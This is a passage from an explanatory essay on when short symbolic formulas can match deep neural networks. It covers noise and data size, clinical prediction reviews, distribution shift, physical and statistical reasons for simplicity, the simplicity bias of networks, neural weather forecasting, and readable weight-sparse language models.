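Fitting noisy labels is therefore the same as fitting clean labels with a larger penalty on size. If λ is 0.01 and the labels are clean, a leaf has to cut the error by one percentage point to be worth adding. With 30 percent label noise, it has to cut the error on clean labels by 2.5 points.

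In the researchers' experiments on re-arrest and credit datasets, the best tree had fewer leaves as the noise rose from 0 to 30 percent, roughly as the formula predicts. Accuracy on test labels without the added noise stayed very stable. The theorem averages over all possible patterns of flipped labels, so the researchers combined 250 noisy copies of each dataset to match it. An analyst has only one copy, and on a small dataset the best tree could differ from the predicted one.

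For linear models, they studied noise in the inputs instead of the labels, with a loss that grows exponentially with the size of a mistake. Adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every input multiplies the expected loss by exp(σ²·W/2), where W is the sum of the squared weights. This penalizes large weights, so the fitted weights shrink. But the formula normally doesn't get shorter, since a linear model with 50 inputs still has 50 terms after such shrinking.

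### From trees to free-form formulas

None of these experiments searched for formulas in exp, log and sin. The closest case is in an earlier version of the theory, *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019), which fits polynomials of increasing degree to 14 regression datasets. Polynomials are formulas, but the analyst fixes their form in advance instead of searching for it. As the degree rose, the best training error at first fell while the Rashomon ratio grew or stayed about the same. Then the error levelled off and the ratio shrank. The researchers suggest choosing the model class at this turning point.

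The penalty formula of Boner and colleagues holds for any class of models and any measure of size, so it also covers formulas that give yes-or-no answers and are penalized for each symbol. It does not cover numerical predictions scored by squared error, where noise adds the same amount to every model's error and leaves the trade-off with size unchanged. For those predictions, description length still favors simpler formulas when noise is high, because its fit term depends on the logarithm of the error and improves less with extra detail. Above a certain noise level, description length therefore favors a trivial formula over the true one.

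The theorem about nearby simple models is harder to apply to short formulas. It needs a short formula close to every good complex model, and most functions have none. The theorem does not establish whether the functions that predict real outcomes are exceptions, which is an empirical question.

Work on medical records does not supply the missing evidence either. *Towards symbolic regression for interpretable clinical decision scores* (Aldeia, Romano and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 10,000 emergency patients to test a symbolic regression program whose formulas can include if-then splits. The program had to reproduce two triage scores that doctors already use, both simple sums of points. Its success shows that it can find a simple rule when one produced the data, but not that a simple rule predicts which patients will get worse.

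### Why small datasets favour small models

A model's expected error on new cases consists of irreducible error, bias and variance. Bias is the error that would remain with unlimited data because the model's form leaves something out. Variance arises because a different sample would have given different constants. For a model fitted by least squares whose constants enter linearly, variance adds about k·s²/N to the mean squared error, where k is the number of constants, s² is the noise variance and N is the number of training points.

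Suppose the noise variance is 1. A short formula has 3 constants and misses structure that adds 0.05 to its squared error. A flexible model has 50 constants and can represent all of the structure.

| Training points | Short formula: error above the irreducible part | Flexible model: error above the irreducible part |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.065 | 0.250 |
| 940 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 10,000 | 0.050 | 0.005 |

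The formula predicts better than the flexible model below 940 points, even though it is wrong, and worse above that. The crossing point is 47·s²/0.05, where s² is the noise variance, so quadrupling s² raises it to 3,760 points. More noise therefore has the same effect as less data, and which model predicts better depends on the number of points relative to the noise. When the noise is large, the two models also differ little in total error. At 10,000 points the formula's error is 1.050 and the flexible model's is 1.005, a difference of about 4 percent.

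If a formula matches a more flexible model because data are scarce, the flexible model should pull ahead as the data grow. The mobility study could not test this, but the cloud-cover study is consistent with it, since networks clearly beat the equation when they had hundreds of millions of samples. Scarcity does not explain the result on the medical charges dataset, where a 19-term polynomial matched boosted trees on 163,000 records.

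A network also has less variance than its number of weights would suggest, because penalties on large weights and early stopping keep it from using all its flexibility. Pre-training constrains a tabular foundation model further by teaching it what typical relationships look like.

Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, tested such networks on simulated patients whose true risk was known, with development sets of 200 to 3,000 patients. The preregistered study measured how far predicted risks were from the true risks of patients with similar predictions. TabPFN-3.5 was equivalent to a penalised logistic regression in 44 of 48 main scenarios and better in the other four, which each had 200 patients and an event rate of 3 percent, or about six events. At 200 patients, the worst model was a generalized additive model, whose predicted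 risks were off by 4.3 to 5.3 points, compared with 1.8 to 4.0 for the logistic regression.

The additive model is moderately flexible, which puts it at a disadvantage in the bias-variance calculation. Pre-training prevented this problem in the network, even though the network has far more weights. So a small dataset is no longer a reliable reason to expect a simple model to beat a network.

The study measured calibration, which is whether the predicted risks are right on average, so it does not show that logistic regression matches networks in accuracy. A model that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell patients apart. The margin for "equivalent" was also so wide that a predictor using the true risks counted as equivalent to, not better than, the logistic regression in 12 of the 48 scenarios.

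### What reviews of clinical prediction found

Medicine has the longest record of direct comparisons, many of them on small and noisy datasets. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covers 71 studies from January 2016 to August 2017 that compared logistic regression with machine learning. The median study had 1,250 patients, 19 candidate inputs and only 8 events (patients with the rarer outcome) per input.

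The review covered 282 comparisons by AUC, on which random guessing scores 0.5. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference was zero. In the other 137, machine learning had an advantage that would raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81. The most common problem was unclear or flawed validation, such as choosing a model's settings on the same data later used to test it. These mistakes favour flexible models, which can adapt more closely to the test cases.

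The estimate of zero difference is imprecise. If logistic regression has an AUC of 0.75, the confidence interval includes machine learning scoring about 3 points higher or 3 to 4 points lower. The review is also dated as evidence about neural networks, because 22 of the 26 studies that tested them used networks with a single hidden layer, and tabular foundation models did not yet exist.

Newer reviews are smaller, and their results differ. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* (2025) covers models that predict which stroke patients will do badly even if doctors reopen the blocked artery. Regression models had an average AUC of 0.83 (range 0.78 to 0.87), while machine learning and deep learning models averaged 0.81 (range 0.65 to 0.98). The reviewers attribute the wider range to small samples and overfitting. *Systematic review and meta-analysis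 of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* (2026) covers a complication of stomach cancer surgery. In tests on outside patients, machine learning models had an AUC of 0.846, compared with 0.775 for regression models. Only two machine learning models and four regression models were tested this way, and the difference was of borderline significance. Both reviews pool models from different studies, so differences between the patients are mixed up with differences between the methods.

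Hospital readmission seems to be a clear case of a noisy outcome. In *Performance of Machine Learning Models in Predicting 30-Day General Medicine Readmissions* (2025), which used Australian hospital data, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.62, random forests 0.60 and XGBoost 0.55. All three were close to guessing, and the simplest model did best. But the paper contrasts these results with an earlier study of older patients with heart failure, which had laboratory results, medication records and measures of physical activity. In that study, XGBoost reached 0.80 and beat logistic regression.

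The two groups of patients differ, so the extra inputs may not explain the whole gap. Still, the contrast shows that the noise in an outcome depends on which inputs were recorded, since noise is whatever those inputs leave unexplained. A formula and a deep network that tie on a table with few useful inputs may no longer tie when the measurements are better.

### When conditions change

All these calculations assume that new cases resemble the training data. Hospitals change their procedures and economies go through cycles, so a flexible model may have learned patterns that later disappear. In *Epistemic Compression*, Lukas (2026) argues that simple models are the better choice in such fields.

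The main medical evidence comes from 68,546 intensive care stays between 2008 and 2019. Lukas trained a neural network and a logistic regression to predict death in hospital using stays from 2008 to 2014, then tested both on later stays without refitting.

| AUC | Training years, 2008–2014 | 2015–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.954 | 0.740 | 0.760 |
| Logistic regression | 0.733 | 0.716 | 0.739 |

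The network's score fell by 0.194 between the first period and the last, while the logistic regression's rose by 0.006. Lukas counts this as a win for the simple model because its score changed less. But the network was more accurate in both later periods, by 0.024 and 0.021. A hospital choosing between the two for 2017 would have ranked patients better with the network.

The network's score probably fell more because of overfitting than because of changing conditions. Lukas describes no held-out patients from 2008 to 2014, so 0.954 appears to be the network's score on cases it had trained on. If medical practice had been drifting away from what the network learned, its score should have kept falling, but it rose slightly between the two later periods. Testing the network on unseen patients from the training years would show which cause mattered more.

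The models also had different inputs, since the network had every numeric column and the logistic regression had nine that an expert chose. One of the nine was the length of the stay, which nobody knows until the stay ends. We therefore cannot tell from this comparison whether a formula with the same information as the network would have closed the two-point gap.

Lukas's loan data are better evidence for simplicity. After a transformer designed for tables was trained on 75,088 loans from 2011 and 2012, its score fell from 0.720 to 0.681 on loans from 2015 and 2016. The score of a logistic regression with eight inputs rose by 0.020 over the same period, to about 0.69 or slightly higher. The simple model was steadier and, once conditions had changed, more accurate, though only by about a point.

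Lukas also scored 15 fields from published results and classified ten of them as changing. Simple models won eight of the ten by Lukas's rule. One of the eight is the intensive-care result. Another is the prediction of re-arrest, where the simple and complex models had the same AUC of 0.65. On accuracy under the new conditions, simple models led in six fields, tied in one and trailed in three. The six include share portfolios, where the comparison involved no neural network, and loans, where simple models led by 0.674 to 0.671 in the worst period.

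## Is the world simple enough for short formulas?

Noise and scarce data can't explain every tie between a formula and a more flexible model, such as the tie on the large medical charges dataset. Another explanation is that the relationships themselves are simple. The counting argument shows that almost no function has a short formula, so if short formulas often predict well, the functions people try to predict must be very unusual. Physicists have suggested several reasons why they might be.

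### Low powers, near neighbours and symmetry

An image of a million pixels, each with 256 possible shades, can take 256^1,000,000 forms. An arbitrary rule for the probability that an image shows a cat would need a separate number for each form, yet neural networks do the job well with thousands or millions of weights. In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) argue that networks can do this because the laws of physics produce only a tiny and very regular fraction of all conceivable data. Where these regularities hold, they also shorten formulas.

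The argument concerns H, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of an observation given its cause, and which physicists call the Hamiltonian. In physics, H is usually a polynomial of degree 2 to 4, for several reasons. Near a resting state, any smooth function resembles a low-degree polynomial. Higher powers also tend to become negligible when people measure only large-scale quantities. And sums of many small effects tend to follow a bell curve, for which H is quadratic.

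Their example is a microphone that records the air pressure at 100 successive moments. A general quadratic in these pressures has 5,151 coefficients, for one constant term, 100 linear terms, 100 squares and 4,950 products of two different pressures. Each further assumption removes some of these coefficients.

| Assumption added | Coefficients left |
|---|---|
| H is quadratic | 5,151 |
| Pressure is measured from its average, so the linear terms vanish | 5,051 |
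| Only neighbouring moments affect each other directly (locality) | 200 |
| The same rule holds at every moment (symmetry) | 3 |

What remains is

H = c + a·(x₁² + … + x₁₀₀²) + b·(x₁x₂ + … + x₉₉x₁₀₀)

This formula fits on one line when dots stand for the omitted terms, but it takes about 800 symbols to write out in full. A symbolic regression program without a summation operator would have to find it term by term.

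A formula for H also gives a formula for prediction. Suppose we want to tell which of two sources made a sound, and each source has an H of this form. By Bayes' rule, the log odds are the difference between the two H's plus a constant, so they have the same form, with three coefficients. No network could predict the source from the sound better than this formula, however much data it had.

Lin and colleagues note that a simple H generally becomes messy when someone records only some of the variables, or records complicated functions of them. Most ordinary tables have this problem. A table of house prices, for example, leaves out many of the causes. Lin and colleagues also expect text, music and drawings to have a more complex H than simple physical systems, though one much closer to the H of natural systems than to a random function.

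### Units remove variables before any fitting

Physical data have another source of simplicity, because the two sides of an equation must have the same units. Take the ball on the ramp, and suppose that the distance d could depend on the time t, the acceleration due to gravity g, the ball's mass m and the ramp's angle θ. Only the mass contains grams, so nothing can cancel them, and m drops out. The only way to make a length from g and t is g·t². The angle has no units, so the law must be

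d = g·t²·f(θ)

for some function f. Four inputs have become one. Trying ten values of each of the four inputs in every combination would take 10,000 experiments, while finding f takes ten. On a single ramp, f is just a number, and the fitted law of 5t² centimetres makes it 0.0051.

The units also let us choose 5.00·t·t over 5.25·t·t − 2.35·t + 4.18 without penalizing length. The longer formula's extra terms require a starting speed and a starting distance, but the ball started from rest at distance zero.

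The symbolic regression program in *AI Feynman* (2019) applies this step automatically before it searches. One of its test cases is Newton's law of gravitation with nine variables: the gravitational constant, two masses and six coordinates. Their units combine kilograms, metres and seconds, so matching units removes three variables and leaves six ratios without units.

The method depends on a complete list of variables. If the ball's radius r also mattered, r/(g·t²) would be another pure number and f would need a second input. The method also helps little with columns that have no units, such as a diagnosis or a satisfaction score.

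### Why detail washes out of totals

Cabanas-Tirapu and colleagues suggested that their formulas for travel between towns work because individual quirks cancel out across millions of people. Suppose each of a town's 100,000 residents has a 1 percent chance of visiting a certain city on a given day. The number of visitors then averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of 31. If half the residents instead have a 0.5 percent chance and the other half 1.5 percent, both figures stay the same. The total depends almost entirely on the average of the 100,000 probabilities, although knowing which half a resident is in would help predict that person's trips. This works only if people decide independently, which they wouldn't if, for example, many of them were going to the same football match.

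Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, measured the effect in a model of particles on a line of sites. At each step a particle stays put or hops up to three sites left or right, and seven parameters give the rates of the seven moves. The researchers calculated how precisely the positions of the particles reveal each combination of parameters. After one step, all seven are equally easy to measure. After several steps, three combinations matter most: the rate R at which the number of particles grows, the average drift v, and the diffusion constant D, which sets how fast the particles spread. The density of particles that started at zero is then close to

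e^(R·t) · exp(−(x − v·t)²/(4·D·t)) / √(4π·D·t)

The other four combinations describe finer details of the shape, which fade as the number of steps grows. For example, excess kurtosis compares the tails of the distribution with those of a bell curve, for which it is 0. If all seven moves are equally likely, the excess kurtosis is −1.25 after one step and −0.0125 after a hundred.

They found something similar in a 13-parameter model of a 64-by-64 grid of tiny magnets. As they ignored more and more of the magnets, only two combinations of parameters stayed important: how far the temperature is from a critical value, and the strength of the outside magnetic field. Models of radioactive decay and cell signalling also have a few combinations that matter far more than the rest. Measuring the least important combinations they compared would take about ten billion times as much data as measuring the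 most important one. Researchers call such models "sloppy", and *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn and Abbott, 2021) describes them as common in economics and engineering too.

Neither the particles nor the magnets showed this pattern when observed in full detail. Short formulas should therefore predict totals and averages better than individual cases. For example, they should predict the number of hospital admissions in a city more accurately than they predict which patients will be admitted.

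Averaging, however, doesn't guarantee a short formula. It reduced the town's 100,000 probabilities to one, but that number could still depend on distance, income and roads in a complicated way. Also, the evidence comes from models that scientists wrote, which may be simpler than the systems they describe.

### Shrinking a model of a cell

*Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to derive a small model from a large one. The example is a model of how a cell responds to a growth signal, with 29 differential equations and 48 parameters. The method finds the combination of parameters that affects the predictions least, pushes it to an extreme value, drops the parameter that no longer matters and refits the rest, then repeats these steps.

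One step shows how a parameter disappears. Many of the reactions in the model have the rate

k·A·B / (K + A)

where A and B are concentrations and k and K are constants. If K is 1,000 and A never exceeds 10, this differs by at most 1 percent from (k/K)·A·B. Only the ratio k/K then matters, so one constant replaces two. By the end, the model had 6 equations and 12 parameters, and it still fitted the same data and made the same predictions. One of the 12 parameters combines seven of the original ones.

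The small model is still a set of differential equations that a computer has to solve step by step, not a closed-form model. Transtrum and colleagues also explain that sloppy models work much like interpolation. A sloppy model's predictions are reliable when they depend on the same combinations of parameters that the data determined. Predicting an experiment that depends on a different combination, perhaps one with a drug that blocks one protein, could require the discarded details.

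### Networks are biased towards simple functions

A large neural network can represent a vast number of functions that fit its training data perfectly, and almost all of them predict new cases badly. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reports an experiment on why training avoids the bad ones. The experiment randomly set the weights of small networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. All the functions that came up frequently had low complexity.

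To measure a function's complexity, researchers write its outputs for all 128 inputs as a string of zeros and ones, and calculate how much a compression method can shorten the string. If the function always outputs "no", the string compresses to almost nothing.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested whether this bias toward simple functions explains why networks predict well. They drew random weights 100 million times for networks with ten layers of 40 units each, and found that the probability of a function fell by about half for each extra bit of complexity. Without a bias, the same function would almost never have come up twice, because there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions.

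That rate matters because the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity. There are 2^50 times as many functions of complexity 100 as of complexity 50, but each is 2^50 times less likely, so a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of either complexity. If the bias were a fifth weaker, so that each complex function was only 2^40 times less likely, the network would compute functions of complexity 100 about 1,000 times as often as functions of complexity 50.

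The researchers weakened the bias by drawing the starting weights from a distribution eight times as wide. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but this was not enough to offset the greater number of complex ones. They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64, with 1,000 random starts. The networks with the weaker bias did clearly worse when the true function was simple, and both versions did badly when it was very complex. A learner with no bias, which picks at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data, did no better than chance.

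Networks with a weaker bias also predicted worse on two standard sets of images. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the success of networks on scientific problems must reflect something about the structure of nature. If so, a network that predicts well has probably learned a simple function, though that function may not have a short formula.

### Simple in which language?

The inference doesn't always hold, because a function can be simple by one measure and complicated by another. The product of 20 numbers can be written in 39 symbols, but Lin and colleagues proved that a network with a single hidden layer needs at least 2^20 units, more than a million, to compute it. A deeper network can multiply the numbers in pairs, using about four units for each of the 19 multiplications.

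Parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, is a harder case. It has a short formula, but changing any single input reverses the answer, so nearby examples are no guide. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a proof that networks with one hidden layer fail to learn such rules, with a guarantee of failure that strengthens exponentially with the number of inputs in the rule. It also cites work showing that transformers favour simple functions so strongly that researchers can construct noisy datasets that transformers fail to learn from.

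The opposite mismatch matters more here, because a network can learn a function that is simple for the network but has no short formula. For images, Mingard and colleagues couldn't compress a list of all possible answers, so they measured how often a small change to an image changes the network's answer. A network that recognises handwritten digits can score as simple on this measure while using every pixel. The digit images have 784 pixels, so a formula that mentions each pixel once has at least 1,567 symbols.

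A formula's length also depends on which operations are allowed. A bend in a straight line, such as the point where a higher tax rate begins, takes one unit in many networks and five symbols as max(0, x − b). With only arithmetic, exp and log, the same bend takes 17 symbols, because the absolute value has to be written as exp(½·log(z·z)). *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues more generally that every predictor favours simplicity under some way of measuring description length. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) questions whether the low-degree polynomials of Lin and colleagues are simple in the symbolic sense.

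So the bias explains how networks can generalize, but it doesn't show that a formula could replace them. Someone still has to find the formula, and distillation has worked mainly where researchers could split the network into parts with few inputs.

### Did scientists choose the simple problems?

In 1960 the physicist Eugene Wigner wrote in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences* that there is "no rational explanation" for how useful mathematics is in science. He compared scientists to a man with a bunch of keys who opens door after door on the first or second try. But physicists may have succeeded so often partly because they studied systems that follow short laws, such as planets and pendulums, and gave up on or never tried most of the others.

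Transtrum and colleagues raise this possibility, asking whether science succeeds outside physics because people study the subjects where they see patterns. They don't think selection explains the success of physics, because averaging over small scales would simplify its laws whoever studied them. For biology, they speculate that living things may be simpler than they look, because evolution would have struggled to produce a cell in which hundreds of parameters each controlled a different important feature. In *Perspectives on theory at the interface of physics and biology*, the physicist William Bialek (2015) disagrees with the many people who take the diversity of life as evidence that physics-style theory is impossible in biology. However, he calls himself an optimist and presents a unified theory as something still to come.

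Artificial networks show both kinds of behaviour. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that simple empirical laws describe some overall properties of networks, including how test performance changes with scale. Yet they acknowledge that training data "have defied simple characterization". A short formula may predict a language model's average performance, but nobody has one that predicts the next word in a sentence.

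Tables that nobody chose for their orderliness offer a partial check on the selection argument. Among Gerber and Lloyd's datasets, polynomials trailed TabPFN by the most in engineering, even though physical laws underlie many of the outcomes there. Polynomials are only one family of formulas, but this result doesn't support the idea that physical origins alone make an outcome easy to express.

A short formula can match a deep network's score and still predict worse on other data. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that problems like vision, which took evolution millions of years to solve, are unlikely to have trivial solutions. A very simple model that scores well on such a problem, even on held-out data, is probably relying on a superficial feature that will fail elsewhere. This is less of a concern for predicting the flow of travellers between towns, where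 the formulas kept working in six new states.

### Programs instead of formulas

Zach Furman offers a rival explanation in *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong. He proposes that neural networks work because training finds simple programs that explain the data. A program here is a calculation built from small steps, each with only a few inputs, in which later steps can reuse earlier results. If he is right, the world could be simple even where no short formula describes it, because formulas can't reuse results this way.

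Furman's clearest example is a small transformer that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It trained on about 30 percent of the possible pairs, first memorised them, and much later began to answer the other pairs correctly. Researchers who examined its weights found that it had learned to place each number on a circle, as an angle. It then adds the angles using trigonometric identities, and scores each possible answer c for the inputs a and b by adding up terms of the form

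cos(2πk·(a + b − c)/113)

for a few whole numbers k. For the right answer, every cosine equals 1. With k = 1 alone, the answer next to the right one would score 0.998, which is nearly as high. With k = 1, 20 and 45, for illustration, the right answer scores 3 and its neighbour only 0.64.

Here the program is also a short formula, but Furman's other main example is not. In InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, units that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues feed into a unit that responds to dogs' heads. Units for windows, wheels and car bodies feed into one for cars. The units for many of these parts share the same edge detectors, so a single formula in terms of the pixels would repeat those detectors an enormous number of times.

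TabularMath shows the difference between programs and formulas. A short program generated every table, but PySR did much worse on problems with conditions, loops or searches than on those with simple algebraic rules. Formulas express such steps badly, even when the program is short.

It is much less certain that networks generally learn programs. Furman presents this as a hypothesis and says that clean results like the one for addition are very rare. He explains this by comparing networks to a computer chip, whose software nobody could work out by probing single transistors. The comparison is fair, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because a network with no readable program doesn't count against it. Furman also points out that nobody has defined what a program is in a space of continuous weights, where one calculation can change gradually into another, or explained how training finds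 good programs without searching through impossibly many.

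## Where do deep networks stay clearly ahead, and why?

Deep networks lead by the widest margins in recognising images, transcribing speech, writing text, predicting protein shapes and forecasting global weather. No known compact formula comes close on any of these tasks, and researchers rarely test one on photographs or sentences. Recent measured comparisons come mostly from weather, where deep networks are compared with physical equations, and from language, where they are compared with networks trained to be readable.

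### Pixels and sounds instead of variables

Most of the formulas that matched a network used inputs that a person had already chosen and named, such as population or distance. One second of speech, recorded at 16,000 samples a second, is instead a list of 16,000 air pressures, none of which means anything by itself. If the speaker starts a hundredth of a second later, every number moves 160 places along the list, even though the word is the same.

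Suppose a formula must detect whether a certain 3-by-3 pattern of light and dark appears anywhere in a 28-by-28 image. Checking one position takes nine weights and a constant, or 37 symbols. The pattern fits in 676 positions, so a formula that repeats the check at each one and takes the largest result has 25,687 symbols, or almost nine pages. A convolutional network, a common design for images, stores the nine weights and the constant once and applies them at every position. If the data were a table with a column for whether the pattern appears, the formula would need only one symbol. Recognising a face takes many such patterns, some built from others, and nobody can list them in advance.

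Text is hard for short formulas because words are arbitrary. Even the simplest rule for language, which guesses the next word from the current one alone, needs a table with an entry for every pair. For a vocabulary of 2,048 words and word fragments, the table has 4.2 million entries. Many of them are set by convention, and by the counting argument almost no table of that size has a short formula.

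### Many weak influences and enough data to measure them

Even with good variables, a short formula predicts poorly if the outcome depends on too many of them. Suppose an outcome is the sum of 1,000 independent influences of equal size, with a total variance of 1. A formula that uses ten of them leaves 0.99 of the variance unexplained, however much data there is. A model with all 1,000 weights can capture every influence, but estimating the weights adds error according to the k·s²/N rule from the earlier bias-variance example.

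With a noise variance of 1 and 10,000 points, that added error is 0.1, so the long model predicts much better. With a noise variance of 100, the added error is 10, and the ten-term formula predicts better until there are about 100,000 points. Image labels have little noise, because people nearly always agree on which photographs show a dog. The next word of a sentence is much less certain, but developers of language models compensate with enormous amounts of text.

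Jacob Buckman's experiment in *Deep Learning Is Better Than Linear Regression* shows how extra capacity improves predictions as data grow. The task is to predict a possibly noisy outcome between 0 and 1 from 256 inputs between −1 and 1. Buckman trained each model on datasets of increasing size and tested it on 40,000 other cases. The table gives the share of variation each model left unexplained at its best, with plenty of data.

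| Model | Constants (approximate) | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 257 | 58% |
| Linear regression with squares | 513 | 52% |
| Linear regression with squares and all products of two inputs | 33,000 | 33% |
| Small network (layers of 32, 32 and 16 units) | 9,800 | 12% |
| Largest network (four layers of 512 units) | 920,000 | 7% |

The network predicted better than linear regression at every dataset size, even with 250 training points, and its lead grew with more data. Linear regression soon stopped improving, because more data reduces the error in its constants but can't make a straight line fit a curve. The larger the dataset, the more the networks gained from extra units. The only ranking that changed with dataset size was among the linear models, where adding squared terms hurt predictions below about 2,500 points and helped above that.

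The short formula in the bias-variance example could win on small datasets because it missed very little structure. Buckman's linear regression leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, so a flexible model doesn't need much data to beat it. The regression is also long. With 256 inputs it has 1,025 symbols, and the version with all the products has about 198,000, or 66 pages.

Buckman calls the task a toy, does not name its subject, and compares the networks only with linear regression. A symbolic regression program or boosted trees might have done much better than the linear models. In the same essay, a large network with only 250 training points for the task predicted better when it was also trained on 25,000 points from a related task. Pre-training helps tabular foundation models in a similar way.

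### A short law with a long calculation

The laws that govern the atmosphere fit on a page. They include Newton's second law for moving air, the conservation of mass, energy and water, and the relation between pressure, temperature and density. As with the swinging pole, these laws give only rates of change, and nobody knows a closed-form expression for the temperature on a future day. *TCBench* (2026), a benchmark for storm forecasts, describes how forecasting centres instead compute numerical solutions from a measured starting state.

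The physical law behind a weather forecast is compact, but forecasting with it takes a huge calculation. A global grid of boxes 10 kilometres wide, in 100 layers, has about 510 million boxes. If the program moves forward ten minutes at a time, a three-day forecast updates every box 432 times, or about 220 billion updates in total. Each update uses the latest values in the neighbouring boxes, so a single formula for one town's temperature would have to repeat the intermediate results so many times that it would be too long to write out. The program also needs extra rules for clouds and other things smaller than a box.

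Protein folding is similar. Fairly short formulas describe the forces between atoms, but simulating a chain of amino acids until it folds takes far too much computation for most proteins. Networks such as AlphaFold predict the final shape without simulating the folding.

A neural weather model has a great many weights but takes much less computing power to run than a physical model. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that it produces a forecast in minutes on one graphics processor, while the physical model needs a supercomputer. Neural models still depend on the physical equations, though. Most start from an estimate of the current weather that a physics-based system prepares, and they learn from records of past weather like ERA5.

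Wessel and colleagues compared two neural systems, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the physical model of the European forecasting centre ECMWF on predictions of air temperature over land in 2022. Each system issues an ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of likely outcomes. The researchers also tested ECMWF's ensemble after a standard statistical correction. In its usual form, the correction replaces the ensemble with a bell curve whose average is a + b·m and whose variance is c + d·v, where m and v are the ensemble's average and variance.

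| Measure | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherGen | Physics with correction | Physics alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in error, three days ahead | 25% | 17% | 14% | – |
| Heat records above every forecast in the ensemble | 9–17% | 11–21% | 9–16% | 39–45% |
| Heat records observed for each one forecast, three days ahead | 0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.72 | 1.48 |

The error measure, the continuous ranked probability score, compares the whole ensemble with the actual temperature. A formula with four constants achieves more than half of the best network's improvement over the physical model, so part of that model's error is a simple, correctable bias. The formula also misses as few records as the networks do, but it forecasts records about 39 percent more often than they occur. The raw ensemble forecasts only two thirds as many records as occur, while the networks forecast nearly the right number.

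Earlier studies found that physical models predict extremes better. Wessel and colleagues attribute this to the way those studies compared single forecasts. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance of 35 degrees and a 20 percent chance of a record 40. A network trained to minimise squared error will forecast the average, 36, while one run of a physical model will sometimes show 40. Scoring both only on the days when a record fell therefore favours the physical model, even if the network's forecasts contain more information. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) used a measure that allows for this difference and found two neural models, GraphCast and FuXi, the most informative about extremes in most settings. The heat study covers only one year and one variable, but the two studies agree.

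Networks also lead at predicting where hurricanes go. In preliminary figures for the 2025 Atlantic season, reported in *Google's new hurricane model was breathtakingly good this season*, five-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's model were off by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for GFS, the main American physical model. GFS was the worst model in that comparison, so the gap overstates the lead over physical models in general. *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), from the Miami television station Local 10, reports that Google's model was again ahead of all other public models in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026.

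Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that, over the 2025 season, ECMWF's neural model predicted hurricane strength no better than OCD5, a simple statistical baseline that forecasters use to define "no skill". The same model had beaten the official human forecast of the storms' tracks. It probably did poorly on strength because it learned from records too coarse to show the narrow ring of strongest winds.

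### The price of a readable language model

Language has no short law to start from, so Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the network itself simpler. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

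They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, or about 86 percent probability on the right answer. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well.

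The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. The network's attention mechanism, which copies information from earlier words, uses the first unit to find the mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. Another circuit averages the number of opening brackets over the text so far to determine whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way.

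A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of the same capability. This is partly because graphics processors do most of their arithmetic on solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for such blocks are about 16 times as fast as the general-purpose ones that scattered weights require. Making a model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both capability and readability, but the researchers struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, reports that this is still a challenge.

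Follow-up work suggests that even the sparse models are only partly readable. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) deleted one weight at a time, had a language model describe when that weight matters, and tested the description on new text. The method found short descriptions that passed this test for about 15 and 10 percent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two dense ones.

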